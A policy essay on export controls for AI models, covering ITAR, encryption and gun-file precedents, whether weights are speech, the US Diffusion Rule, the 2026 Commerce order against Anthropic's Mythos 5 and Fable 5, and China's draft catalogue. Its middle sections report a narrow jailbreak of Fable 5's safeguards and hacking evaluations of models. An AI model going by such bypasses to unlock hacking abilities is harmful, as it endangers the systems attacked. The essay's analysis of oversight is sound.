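If someone in China asks an American model for a guidance design and gets one, that person is the recipient of the export. Just Security concludes that the most defensible choice of exporter is the company that developed the model and gave the user access. Civil penalties don't depend on intent, so the company might be liable even if the user tricked the model. The article doesn't cover open-weight models, which are harder because the user may run the model at home, where the developer never learns of the request.

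A company would often have a good defence if its model only repeated what is already on the internet. This defence has limits, because a model can combine scattered public facts into a design that nobody has published. Under ITAR, information also enters the public domain only through certain routes, such as bookshops, libraries and university research, and answering one user does not publish the information to the world.

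Compliance is difficult. An expert may take hours to decide whether a technical document is controlled. Whether sending it requires a licence then depends on who receives it and where. The same information might be free to send to a Canadian in Canada, count as a deemed export if shared with a South African in the United States, and be illegal to send to a Russian in Russia. A chatbot answers in seconds, often without any record of the user's location or citizenship. If developers blocked every subject on the American control lists, they would block much of aerospace and advanced manufacturing, and users could turn to Chinese models.

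Neither American agency has issued authoritative guidance on this. Just Security proposes strict expectations for the most sensitive technologies and looser ones for the rest, because a standard of zero failures is probably unachievable. For models used only internally, it recommends the technology control plans that universities and weapons laboratories already use. These plans work because the laboratory knows who its employees are, and they include logs, staff screening and limits on access.

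### Encryption code, hacking tools and gun files

Governments have tried to control weapon-related files before. In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. The department told him he needed a licence, because encryption software was then on the American munitions list. He sued in 1995, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for him 2–1. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to express ideas. The government therefore could not make them get permission before publishing it.

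The full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the government relaxed its rules to let people post encryption source code online if they notified the authorities. A judge dismissed the case in 2003.

By then the old controls had become hard to defend on practical grounds. The State Department had let a book of encryption code leave the country but refused a licence for a disk containing the same code. Supporters of the encryption program PGP had printed its source code as a book, sent it to Europe and scanned it back into a computer.

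People now draw opposite lessons from this history. *The Open-Weight Paradox* says courts have consistently treated code as protected speech. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* says the debates that followed the encryption suits established that governments can control code. Each is partly right, because code has some protection but a government may still regulate its function. Another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but it left a lower court to decide whether the export rules were valid. In 2001 the Second Circuit agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

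In December 2013 the Wassenaar members added an entry on "intrusion software", which evades a computer's defences to take data or alter how a program runs. They were concerned about companies selling spyware to repressive governments. To avoid restricting all such code, they applied the control to the systems that generate, deliver or command it, and to the technology for developing it.

Security researchers objected that this still covered their ordinary work. A researcher who finds a flaw in a foreign company's product has to tell the company how an attacker could use it, and that explanation might count as technology for developing intrusion software. When the Commerce Department proposed a strict American version in 2015, it received hundreds of comments, most of them critical. It dropped the proposal and went back to the other members, who agreed in 2017 to exempt vulnerability disclosure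 and cyber incident response. The American rule took effect only in March 2022, more than eight years after the original entry.

The entry did have some effect in Europe. In 2016 Italy withdrew the general export licence of Hacking Team, a spyware company in Milan, which then had to seek approval for individual sales outside the European Union. A control on files can work against a known company that sells to known customers. The Wassenaar Arrangement has since added narrower versions of the two exemptions to the munitions entry on offensive cyber software. A rule on models that find vulnerabilities would probably need similar exemptions, because defenders use such models too.

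The files for 3D-printed guns are the closest precedent for a published model. In May 2013 the Texas group Defense Distributed posted the files for the Liberator, a mostly plastic pistol that people could print at home. Within days the State Department ordered the group to take them down because posting them might have been an unlicensed export. The group complied, but people had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times, and copies spread to other sites.

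Defense Distributed sued in 2015 but failed to get an early order in its favour, and an appeals court upheld the denial in 2016 without deciding the free-speech question. The government settled in 2018, agreeing to let the group publish, but several states sued and blocked the settlement. In 2020 the federal government moved most guns and their files from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's, whose controls usually stop applying once a file is published. The exception is gun files posted online in a format ready for a 3D printer or machine tool, which still need a licence.

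This exception could be a model for a rule on weights. It restricts only files that a machine can use to make a gun and leaves people free to publish explanations of how guns work. Weights are ready to use in the same way, because a computer can run them at once, while a person learns almost nothing by reading them. However, such a rule can do little after a leak. The Liberator's files have been available somewhere online since 2013.

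### Are model weights speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and American courts are most suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that make people get permission before they publish. Requiring a licence to publish weights would be a prior restraint if weights are speech. Vagle (2026) considers it unresolved whether they are, but thinks any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless (*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*).

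Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues against First Amendment protection by contrasting weights with source code. Programmers read one another's source code, whereas weights function mainly as instructions to a machine. The judges in Bernstein's case cautioned that not all software is expressive and left open the status of code that only a machine can read. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, likewise think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. But they regard restrictions on releasing open models as an administrative prior restraint, which suggests that denying protection to the weights alone wouldn't end the dispute.

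The case for free-speech protection is strongest for language models. An article in Lawfare, an online journal of law and national security, argues that these models are made from human expression and model it, so they have a good claim to being "pure speech". If courts agreed, they would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a rule serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary.

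In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) relies on two other doctrines. The first is Americans' right to receive ideas whatever their source. The second is the right to editorial control, which the Supreme Court recently affirmed in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a case about social media. Barthold argues that AI companies exercise this control when they choose training data, set a model's objectives and shape its guardrails.

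Barthold's argument is mainly about model outputs, and others dispute it even there. Salib, in the *Washington University Law Review*, argues that an AI output is not a communication from any protected speaker. In Salib's view, the First Amendment would still apply, but less strictly, as it does to regulation of loudspeakers and other tools for speech. Another Lawfare article, *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, takes a similar view, noting that a chatbot can express an opinion that its user and everyone at the company reject, which makes it hard to say whose speech the opinion is. The article accepts that some laws on weights and outputs could still be unconstitutional.

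These arguments apply very unevenly to the two kinds of AI weapon. A drone's object detector draws boxes around things like trucks and doesn't converse or edit, so the "pure speech" argument hardly applies to it. A researcher who wanted to publish one would have to rely on the scientific value of its weights. The speech argument is much stronger for a general-purpose language model, even one that can find software vulnerabilities. The analogy with gun files is also weaker for language models, because most people use them for harmless purposes, while a pistol file is used to make a pistol.

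Whether the weights are being published also matters. A company that sends closed weights to one foreign customer is delivering a product, and requiring a licence for that resembles ordinary export control. Posting weights for the whole world looks far more like publication, and a government cannot undo it.

When officials license speech, courts require safeguards set out in a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship in Maryland. The censor must decide quickly, any delay before a court reviews the decision must be short, and the censor must go to court to justify a refusal. The panel in Bernstein's case faulted the encryption rules because they set no firm time limit, gave officials too much discretion and offered no real review by a judge. A licensing office for weights could meet those requirements only if it could test a new model and defend its findings in court within weeks.

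## What happened when the United States controlled models directly?

The United States has twice put AI models themselves under export control. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a general rule about where companies could keep the weights of the most advanced models, but never enforced it. In June 2026 the department wrote to one company, Anthropic, about who could use two of its models, and Anthropic switched both off worldwide the same day.

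### The AI Diffusion Rule

The 2025 AI Diffusion Rule appeared in the last days of the Biden administration and mostly concerned chips. Its new entry for models, 4E091, covered the weights of closed models whose training took 10^26 operations or more. The official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), counted fine-tuning towards that total, but not collecting and preparing data. In principle, a company needed a licence to send these weights anywhere in the world, and officials would usually refuse one unless the destination was one of 18 listed partners, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan.

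The bureau chose to control weights because the other parts of a model are easier to obtain. Developers often publish their architectures, and engineers can work out many of the unpublished ones. Someone who holds the weights can also remove a model's safeguards more easily than someone who can only send it requests.

The bureau set the threshold at 10^26 training operations because companies already stored the weights of smaller models worldwide, and foreign developers offered comparable models. It called compute a "reasonable proxy" for performance and promised to consider better measures if they appeared.

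The entry didn't cover open-weight models. The bureau knew of none above the threshold and judged that, for now, their benefits outweighed their risks. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, because nobody has a reason to steal a model when a better one is free to download.

Under this exemption, officials would estimate how much compute a developer needed to match the best published model on common benchmarks, and any closed model trained with less was exempt. If matching that model took 4 × 10^26 operations, the threshold for closed models would rise from 10^26 to 4 × 10^26. A published model could also receive further training of up to a quarter of the estimate, or 10^26 operations in this example, before the result needed a licence. This allowance was never less than 2 × 10^25 operations.

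Every strong open release would therefore have loosened the control on closed models. The exemption also meant that a company that couldn't get a licence to send its weights to one customer in Brazil could have posted them online for everyone, including that customer, without asking permission. The rule depended on the leading developers wanting to keep their weights private for commercial reasons.

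American companies, and companies from the 18 partners, could store weights securely without a licence in almost any country except those the bureau considers "of concern", which include China. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the regulations, lists the conditions. The weights had to be on devices that no other organisation used. The building could have no windows in the server area and needed either patrolling guards or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. An outside assessor had to certify the site every year. Former employees of the Chinese government, army or intelligence services could not enter it unescorted.

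Another condition limited how fast data could leave. The operator had to work out how much output each connection to the weights needed for its legitimate job, and cap it there. If someone could still extract the whole file through that connection within six months, the operator had to restrict the connection to a few well-defined functions and secure it against theft. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each fills 2 terabytes, so extracting it in six months would take about 127 kilobytes a second, far less than a home internet connection carries.

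The rule also reached models that foreign companies trained abroad. American law already claims authority over some foreign goods that factories make with American technology. The rule treated a data centre as the factory and the weights as its product. A French company that trained a closed model above the threshold in France, on chips covered by the American regulations, would have needed American permission to send the weights to an Indian customer. Fine-tuning the model afterwards on other chips would not have changed this. The bureau found that many foreign developers of advanced models used, or planned to use, chips covered by the regulations.

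The bureau put no new limits on using the models through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software send requests to a model on another company's servers. It wanted foreigners to benefit from the models while the weights stayed in secure buildings. It also exempted the foreign employees of companies based in the United States or the partner countries, so a Chinese engineer at an American developer could work with the weights without a licence under this entry.

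Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, saying it "stifled American innovation", as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* recounts. The text stayed in the regulations until November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mainly about chips and remote computing, removed it and confirmed that the department had never enforced it. So nobody knows whether the storage conditions would have kept weights safe, or whether foreign developers would have accepted American authority over their own models.

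### How Mythos 5 and Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic restricted its Mythos models before the government did. In April 2026, it gave an early version only to selected companies and agencies so they could find and fix flaws in their own systems, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). *Sovereign by necessity* reports that this version had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser.

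On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5, the version for the general public, had the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5 but more safeguards (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

Three days later, at 5:21 pm Washington time on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence to export or transfer either model to any destination worldwide or to any "foreign person", according to the text printed in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). That term covers everyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, so the order applied to some of Anthropic's own staff. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire,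 Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that later represented a customer suing over the order.

Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, since an internet address may suggest what country someone is in but not their citizenship. So the company disabled both models for everyone, including the Americans whom the letter still allowed to use them. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, lost access while evaluating them. The European Union had spent weeks negotiating access to Mythos and lost it within days of the offer.

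More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked Lutnick on 14 June to lift the restrictions. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans from the House of Representatives sent him twelve questions about his evidence and legal authority.

On 26 June Lutnick relaxed the order for Mythos 5. Anthropic could now supply it without a licence to a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and its own foreign employees. The list contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove. The department had evaluated the risk of diversion and concluded that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to the letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5, the model with more safeguards, stayed offline.

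Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 was publicly available again the next day. Anthropic agreed to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release and to assign research teams to the government's security concerns. It also planned to develop a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for rating the seriousness of jailbreaks, which are requests phrased so that a model ignores its safeguards.

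### The government's reasons and the company's objections

Officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), based on a copy of the letter. Bloomberg noted that the letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

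The immediate cause was apparently an American company's report that researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the concern as access to the model's unrestricted hacking abilities. These include finding unreported vulnerabilities and writing working code to exploit them.

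If that was right, the government had good reason to hurry. Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public because of what it could do, and Fable 5 differed from it only in its safeguards. A bypass that worked generally would have given anyone with an account something close to Mythos. The danger was already real after the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025, and no one could have undone any intrusions that took place while officials drafted a public rule.

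Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed that the bypass worked generally. The government had given the company only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass.

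Anthropic said it had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours with the American government, the British institute and private firms. It said no tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release. Anthropic warned that if regulators recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, new releases would essentially stop across the industry.

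Anthropic suspected that no developer could yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and it thought someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. It planned to make jailbreaks narrow or hard to develop, watch for them and shut them down quickly, and it kept customers' data for 30 days for this purpose. So the two sides disagreed less about whether the safeguards could fail than about how much failure justified a recall. On the public evidence, the reported bypass gave attackers little they didn't already have. But outsiders saw only Anthropic's description of that evidence, because the government published no technical findings of its own.

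Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute and based on technical facts. The members of Congress asked about much the same things in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), including whether the department had tested other models, open-weight ones among them, against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that they believed the statute required. S&P Global (2026) reported that in July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't require one.

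The lack of a clear process was more damaging because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. That dispute doesn't prove the June order was retaliation, but published criteria would have made the suspicion easier to dismiss.

### Is access to a model an export?

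The letter cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

It also cited a regulation on military intelligence. The regulation lets the bureau tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports if there is an unacceptable risk that they will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries. Lawyers call this notice an "is informed" letter. It goes confidentially to one company, so the government can act quickly, but other developers have to guess the standard.

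The regulation names countries including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the letter covered every foreign person, including British and Canadian users. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding of risk a factual basis, but finds no precedent for using the regulation to require licences worldwide.

The larger dispute is whether anything was exported at all. When a developer in Toronto uses Fable 5 to draft a program, the request goes to a server, which runs the model and sends back text. The weights stay where they are, and the developer never sees them or the model's source code.

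Before June 2026 the department had consistently treated this kind of transaction as a service. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, the bureau said that letting a foreigner use software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. For foreigners inside the United States, the regulations count something as an export only if there is a "release" of technology or source code. The bureau explained in 2016 that theoretical or potential access is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology.

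The *Harvard Law Review* essay argues that the department's best answer would be distillation, which can transfer a model's abilities without transferring its weights. Anthropic itself has complained that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek distill its models.

The essay responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Computers run object code, which is translated from a program's source code. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from the object code, with difficulty, but the regulations still exclude object code from the rule on releases to foreigners. The essay argues that a chatbot's answer likewise shouldn't count as a release just because it could be used for distillation.

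This is a persuasive reading of the regulations, but distillation can still carry abilities out of the country, and a control on weights alone doesn't prevent that. That risk would justify limits on suspicious bulk querying more readily than a ban on every foreign user, since most of them send far too few requests to train a model.

The letter named the models themselves as the controlled technology, whereas Mayer Brown notes that the department had previously controlled only weights or source code. The word "models" in the regulatory definition of technology dates from 1996 or earlier, so its drafters didn't have today's AI in mind. The letter also didn't identify any item that would satisfy the "required" test. Rozenshtein has suggested that a model's individual answers could count as technology if they help someone build a controlled item. The *Harvard Law Review* essay considers this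 idea but finds it absent from the letter, which was about whole models.

A bill before Congress in June, the Remote Access Security Act, would have given the bureau explicit power over remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that existing law doesn't provide that power. This is fairly weak evidence, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt. Sanctions law does cover some cloud services, as in the measures against Russia. But the Treasury Department administers it under a different statute, which bars the government from restricting "informational materials", and a language model's answers may well count as such materials.

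A court nearly had to decide whether the order was lawful. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government in federal court in Washington. Its product relied on models from Anthropic, which was not a party to the suit, and some of Legion's developers were Canadians working in Canada. Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the export control statute and asked the court to set it aside.

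Legion dropped the suit in July, after the models became available again. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes Legion's lawyer calling the case a test of "whether a federal agency can shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning". No judge ruled on that question. The department could send a similar letter again, and the recipient would face the same uncertainty.

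Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could identify the technical features that concern it and publish them as an entry in the temporary category it used in 2020 for geospatial software. This would be more predictable because every developer would know in advance whether a model was covered.

### From the file to the user

Under the Diffusion Rule, a company could serve a model to people in most of the world as long as the weights stayed in an approved building. The June letter instead restricted who could use the model, and the location of the weights hardly mattered. An American could use Fable 5 but a Canadian couldn't, even if both sent requests to the same server.

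One clear advantage of a rule about access is that it deals with what an attacker usually needs, which is the model's help rather than its weights. The hackers who misused Anthropic's tool in 2025 never had the weights, so the Diffusion Rule's storage conditions would not have hindered them.

The weakness of controlling who can use a model is that someone has to know who the users are. The June order had a much broader effect than its text required. A company that had verified its customers' identities could have shut out foreigners and kept serving Americans. The arrangement of 26 June avoided this problem by listing organisations instead of nationalities, since a provider can identify organisations from its contracts. That works for 100 companies and agencies defending their own systems, but not for a product with hundreds of millions of users, and it leaves out any defender who isn't on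 the list.

A second copy of the weights is a bigger problem than even determined users with false papers. The government could stop all use of two models with one letter because Anthropic held the weights and ran the service. The government didn't have to find any copies or persuade other countries to cooperate. If Anthropic had published the weights in April, the same letter would have shut down Anthropic's service but not the downloaded copies.

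A similar comparison arose within weeks, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, which the company planned to publish by 27 July. British and American government testers compared its hacking abilities with those of the leading closed models, whose safeguards they had switched off. *Sovereign by necessity* reports that Kimi K3 broke all the way through a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. In 41 tests on recent flaws in a browser component, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code, while the best closed models did so about 20 times. Kimi K3 is therefore well behind the models that Lutnick restricted, but its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attacks, and an order to an American company has no effect on it.

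Both measures are even less able to cover the onboard models in drones, because these models fall far below the threshold and there is no intermediary company that could refuse a request.

When one company holds the weights, the government may not need a formal order. In the same week as the partial exemption, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. Neither that request nor Anthropic's undertakings after the order required anyone to decide whether access to a model counts as an export. Chatham House criticises this kind of control as unpredictable, and points out that restricting a model just before or after its release doesn't slow the development of the next one.

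The order may also have weakened the dependence on American models that made it effective. Allied governments learned in June that Washington can, within hours, withdraw a model they rely on, whatever their relations with the United States. *Sovereign by necessity* advises them to negotiate guarantees of access and to keep open-weight models in reserve. A government that follows this advice will have models that Washington cannot switch off, and a future order will achieve less the more capable those models are.

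## Can a rule turn on a model's training data or origin?

The Diffusion Rule was based on the number of operations used to train a model, and Lutnick's letter named two products, so neither American measure depended on training data. In October 2026 China proposed a rule under which a model's training data can determine whether it may leave the country. The American military also has rules that depend on who developed a model.

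### Announcement No. 48

China's commerce and science ministries issued Announcement No. 48 on 16 October. The commerce ministry's official text (商务部, 2026) contains a draft, which has no legal force yet, and a registration duty that began the same day.

The draft would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of controlled technology exports, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. It would prohibit the export of 14 and restrict the export of 26. According to the introduction to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation of the catalogue's previous version, prohibited technologies may not leave China under any circumstances, while restricted ones may leave after a review under other laws. The public could comment on the draft until 15 November, and no final version appears to have followed by early December.

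Until the revised catalogue takes effect, a Chinese company must register before it exports any technology on the draft list. The requirement also covers exports already under way. A company is treated as exporting technology if it sells it to a foreign buyer, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control, and the ministry can add other cases by notice. The company has to name the recipient and the destination, describe the technology and its intended use, and estimate the price. The announcement gives no grounds for refusing a registration. A ministry spokesperson quoted in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) said registration was meant to find out what companies want to export and to guard against possible risks.

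### Core data, important data and traces

The draft's annex would prohibit the export of large models trained on China's "core data" and restrict the export of those trained on "important data". Both categories already exist in Chinese law. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, core data are those that bear on national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods and major public interests. Important data rank one level below, and leaking them could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health. Ministries and regional governments list the important data in their own fields.

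Under the Chinese draft, controls on training data carry over to the weights, a question American law leaves open. This holds even if nobody could extract a single record from the finished model. An official would need to show only that the data went in, not that the model had memorised any of it or could do anything dangerous.

The annex exempts traces of important data of up to 0.1 percent, which allows a lot of material in a large model. If a developer trains on 17 trillion word fragments and officials measure the share in fragments, 0.1 percent is 17 billion fragments, or more than 100,000 full-length books. The developer could also get under the limit by adding public text, without removing anything sensitive.

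Fine-tuning makes the percentage even less informative. Suppose the developer trains the same model further on a billion fragments of air-defence records. Those records make up about 0.006 percent of all the model's training data, far below the limit, yet they may be the reason an army wants the model. They are also 100 percent of the fine-tuning data, so the result depends heavily on which stage of training the official counts.

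To apply the test, an official would need a complete inventory of the training data, a decision on how to classify each source, and some assurance that the developer had left nothing out. The official couldn't get any of this from the weights, and technical methods of proving what data a model was trained on are still limited. Chinese officials can demand records from a company in Beijing or Hangzhou and question its engineers. A foreign government that received the same model would have only the file and whatever the company had chosen to publish. The data test therefore suits a national export rule much better than a treaty.

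The test also gives developers a reason to keep poor records, because a company that documents its use of important data creates the evidence that it needs a licence. A sensible rule would put the burden of proof on the exporter, so that missing records count against it.

### Size and rank

The annex has a second set of tests that don't depend on the training data. A large model comes under control if its training took 10^26 FLOP, if it has 2 trillion parameters (weights), or if it ranks among the top ten in the world. The FLOP threshold is the same as in the American Diffusion Rule.

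The tests on compute and parameters overlap less than they seem to. Training compute is usually estimated as 6 × weights × fragments, so a model with 2 trillion weights reaches 10^26 FLOP after about 8.3 trillion fragments, roughly half the text in the earlier example. But many of the largest models use only a small share of their weights to process each fragment, and only that share counts in the estimate. A model that uses 50 billion of its 2 trillion weights at a time wouldn't reach 10^26 FLOP until it had processed about 333 trillion fragments, so the compute test almost certainly wouldn't cover it, although the parameter test would.

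The number of parameters is easiest for an official to check, since anyone with the model file can count them in moments. Training compute is harder to check. The official would need training logs, or records of how many chips the developer used and for how long, and would have to decide whether to count failed runs and earlier models.

A ranking is public, at least for released models, but it changes. A model might be ninth when its developer signs a contract and thirteenth when the customer expects delivery. Rankings also differ from one benchmark to another, and a developer could delay publishing scores. Still, this is the only one of the three tests that keeps up with progress without being revised. If engineers learn to build a leading model with a tenth of the compute, that model will still rank in the top ten. The ministry has to update fixed numbers in the catalogue itself, and the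 spokesperson promised to remove technologies as they become outdated.

The data tests and the scale tests both apply to large models. A drone's object detector is probably too small to count as one, whatever data its developer trained it on.

### Defence agents and hacking tools

Other items in the draft depend on what a system is for. One would prohibit the export of some high-performance agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by operating other software. The wording quoted in 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) covers those used specially or mainly for critical information infrastructure, the defence industry, core government work and similarly sensitive purposes.

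This is close to the "specially designed" test in the Wassenaar lists, and the evidence would be similar: contracts, design documents, fine-tuning examples and measured performance. Because of the word "mainly", coverage would also depend on who buys the agent. If a company sells an agent to a hundred banks and one missile manufacturer, the item would probably not cover it, but it would cover a version adapted for the missile manufacturer. An army could still get much the same tool by buying the ordinary version and adapting it privately.

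The draft would prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code or mutate it (rewrite it so that defences no longer recognise it). It would only restrict exports of technology that uses AI to find vulnerabilities. The ministry says it is worried that criminals or other non-state groups could obtain such tools and use them to attack infrastructure, defence and government systems.

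The division makes sense for specialised products, because defenders must find flaws before fixing them and have much less need for self-altering malware. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose model that can both find flaws and write such malware. If the item covers any model with the ability, China would have to prohibit exports of its strongest programming models. If it covers only tools built for attack, those models would not be covered, just as they are not covered by the Wassenaar entry on offensive cyber software. The ministry has said that most AI technology will remain free to export, which suggests the narrower reading. Officials would apply that reading by studying the product's design, whereas the broader one would require hacking tests like those British and American testers ran on Kimi K3.

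### Using a model and handing it over

The draft treats remote use very differently from Lutnick's letter. Writing for Xinhua, the state news agency, 谢 and 黄 (2026) report in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* the spokesperson's explanation that the test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. Installing a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad is therefore an export, but letting foreigners use it through an API, a website or an app is not.

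Anyone in Canada, including a criminal, could thus use a restricted Chinese model without a licence from Beijing. This is because the catalogue has long been used to protect industrial know-how. CSET took the addition of battery technologies in 2025 as a sign that China was confident of its lead in them. Cui Fan, a trade scholar quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), says the revision should stop others from "cherry-picking" advanced Chinese technology. A foreign customer who sends requests to a server in China doesn't obtain the know-how, except by distillation, which API access still allows. The control does little to prevent harmful use of the model's abilities.

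Two further exclusions matter for weapons. 谢 and 黄 list lightweight deployment on a local device among the activities outside the rules on large models. The spokesperson presumably had phones and office machines in mind, but a compressed model on a drone's processor would also qualify. The buyer would hold the weights and could copy them. The catalogue also doesn't cover products made with a listed technology, so a finished drone with a model inside would fall under China's separate controls on drones, if any applied. The spokesperson described the exclusions for remote and on-device use as applying to restricted models and offered nothing similar for prohibited ones.

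The catalogue does not cover technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. If Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in July as planned, any army can download the model, and it is exempt even though its 2.8 trillion parameters are well above the limit.

New open releases of restricted technology would need an automatic licence, which the ministry says a company would get more or less on filing. A company deploying a restricted model on its own cloud abroad could get the same treatment. The Diffusion Rule had a comparable gap for open releases, but under the Chinese version the government would hear about a release beforehand and could object if officials acted quickly.

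### The DeepSeek and MiniMax registrations

Within a week of the announcement, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV reported that two leading Chinese developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had registered. 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) reports that the companies had completed the registration procedure for open release and for licensing models overseas, and that MiniMax's registration covered some recent models and some it had yet to release. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) less precisely presented the registration as state approval.

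Calling it "approval" is an overstatement, because the licensing rules are still a draft. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that people abroad were already using DeepSeek's models, so the registrations did not open foreign markets for the first time.

The registrations show that the ministry will handle open releases through this system, although its form suits them poorly. The form has entries for recipient, destination and intended use, but weights posted online have no particular recipient or use and can go to any country. The government therefore learns which model is being released and when, but little about where it will go.

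One founder of an AI start-up told 财联社 that small companies had previously had to guess where the legal limits lay, so they had often held back from foreign business. They now have two successful registrations as a precedent. These registrations are less useful as a guide to the data tests, since neither company is reported to have declared any important data.

### Where a military model comes from

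American procurement law addresses a model's origin by restricting what the government can buy and use. Section 848 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2020 bars the Pentagon from buying or operating drones that are made in China, have Chinese cameras, radios or flight controllers, or use operating software developed in China. Congress later extended the rule to Russia, Iran and North Korea.

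Section 1532 of the act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to keep its systems and devices free of AI developed by DeepSeek or by High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind it. The section also covers AI from other developers tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

DeepSeek's own weights plainly fall under this ban, even on a Pentagon server with no connection to China. It is much less clear whether the ban covers a model that an American contractor makes by downloading and fine-tuning those weights. The contractor could say it developed the resulting model. The Pentagon could answer that DeepSeek did nearly all of the training and the contractor only adjusted the result.

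A model can have origins in more than one country. In early 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to answer questions it had avoided because of Chinese censorship. DeepSeek had already fine-tuned versions of Llama, from the American company Meta, on R1's answers. If the last company to train a model counts as its developer, Perplexity's model is American and DeepSeek's versions of Llama are Chinese, even though DeepSeek did most of the training for the first and Meta did most of it for the second.

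Onboard models have the same problem on a smaller scale. YOLOv10 is a free object detector that researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing released in 2024. They trained it on a public collection of images from Microsoft, and the YOLO series began at the University of Washington. Suppose a drone manufacturer in Ohio fine-tunes YOLOv10 on American combat footage. Section 848 would apply only if the detector's weights count as "operating software" and if Tsinghua, rather than the manufacturer, developed them. Otherwise, the Pentagon could buy the drone with a Chinese model interpreting its camera's images, even though it could not buy the drone with a Chinese camera.

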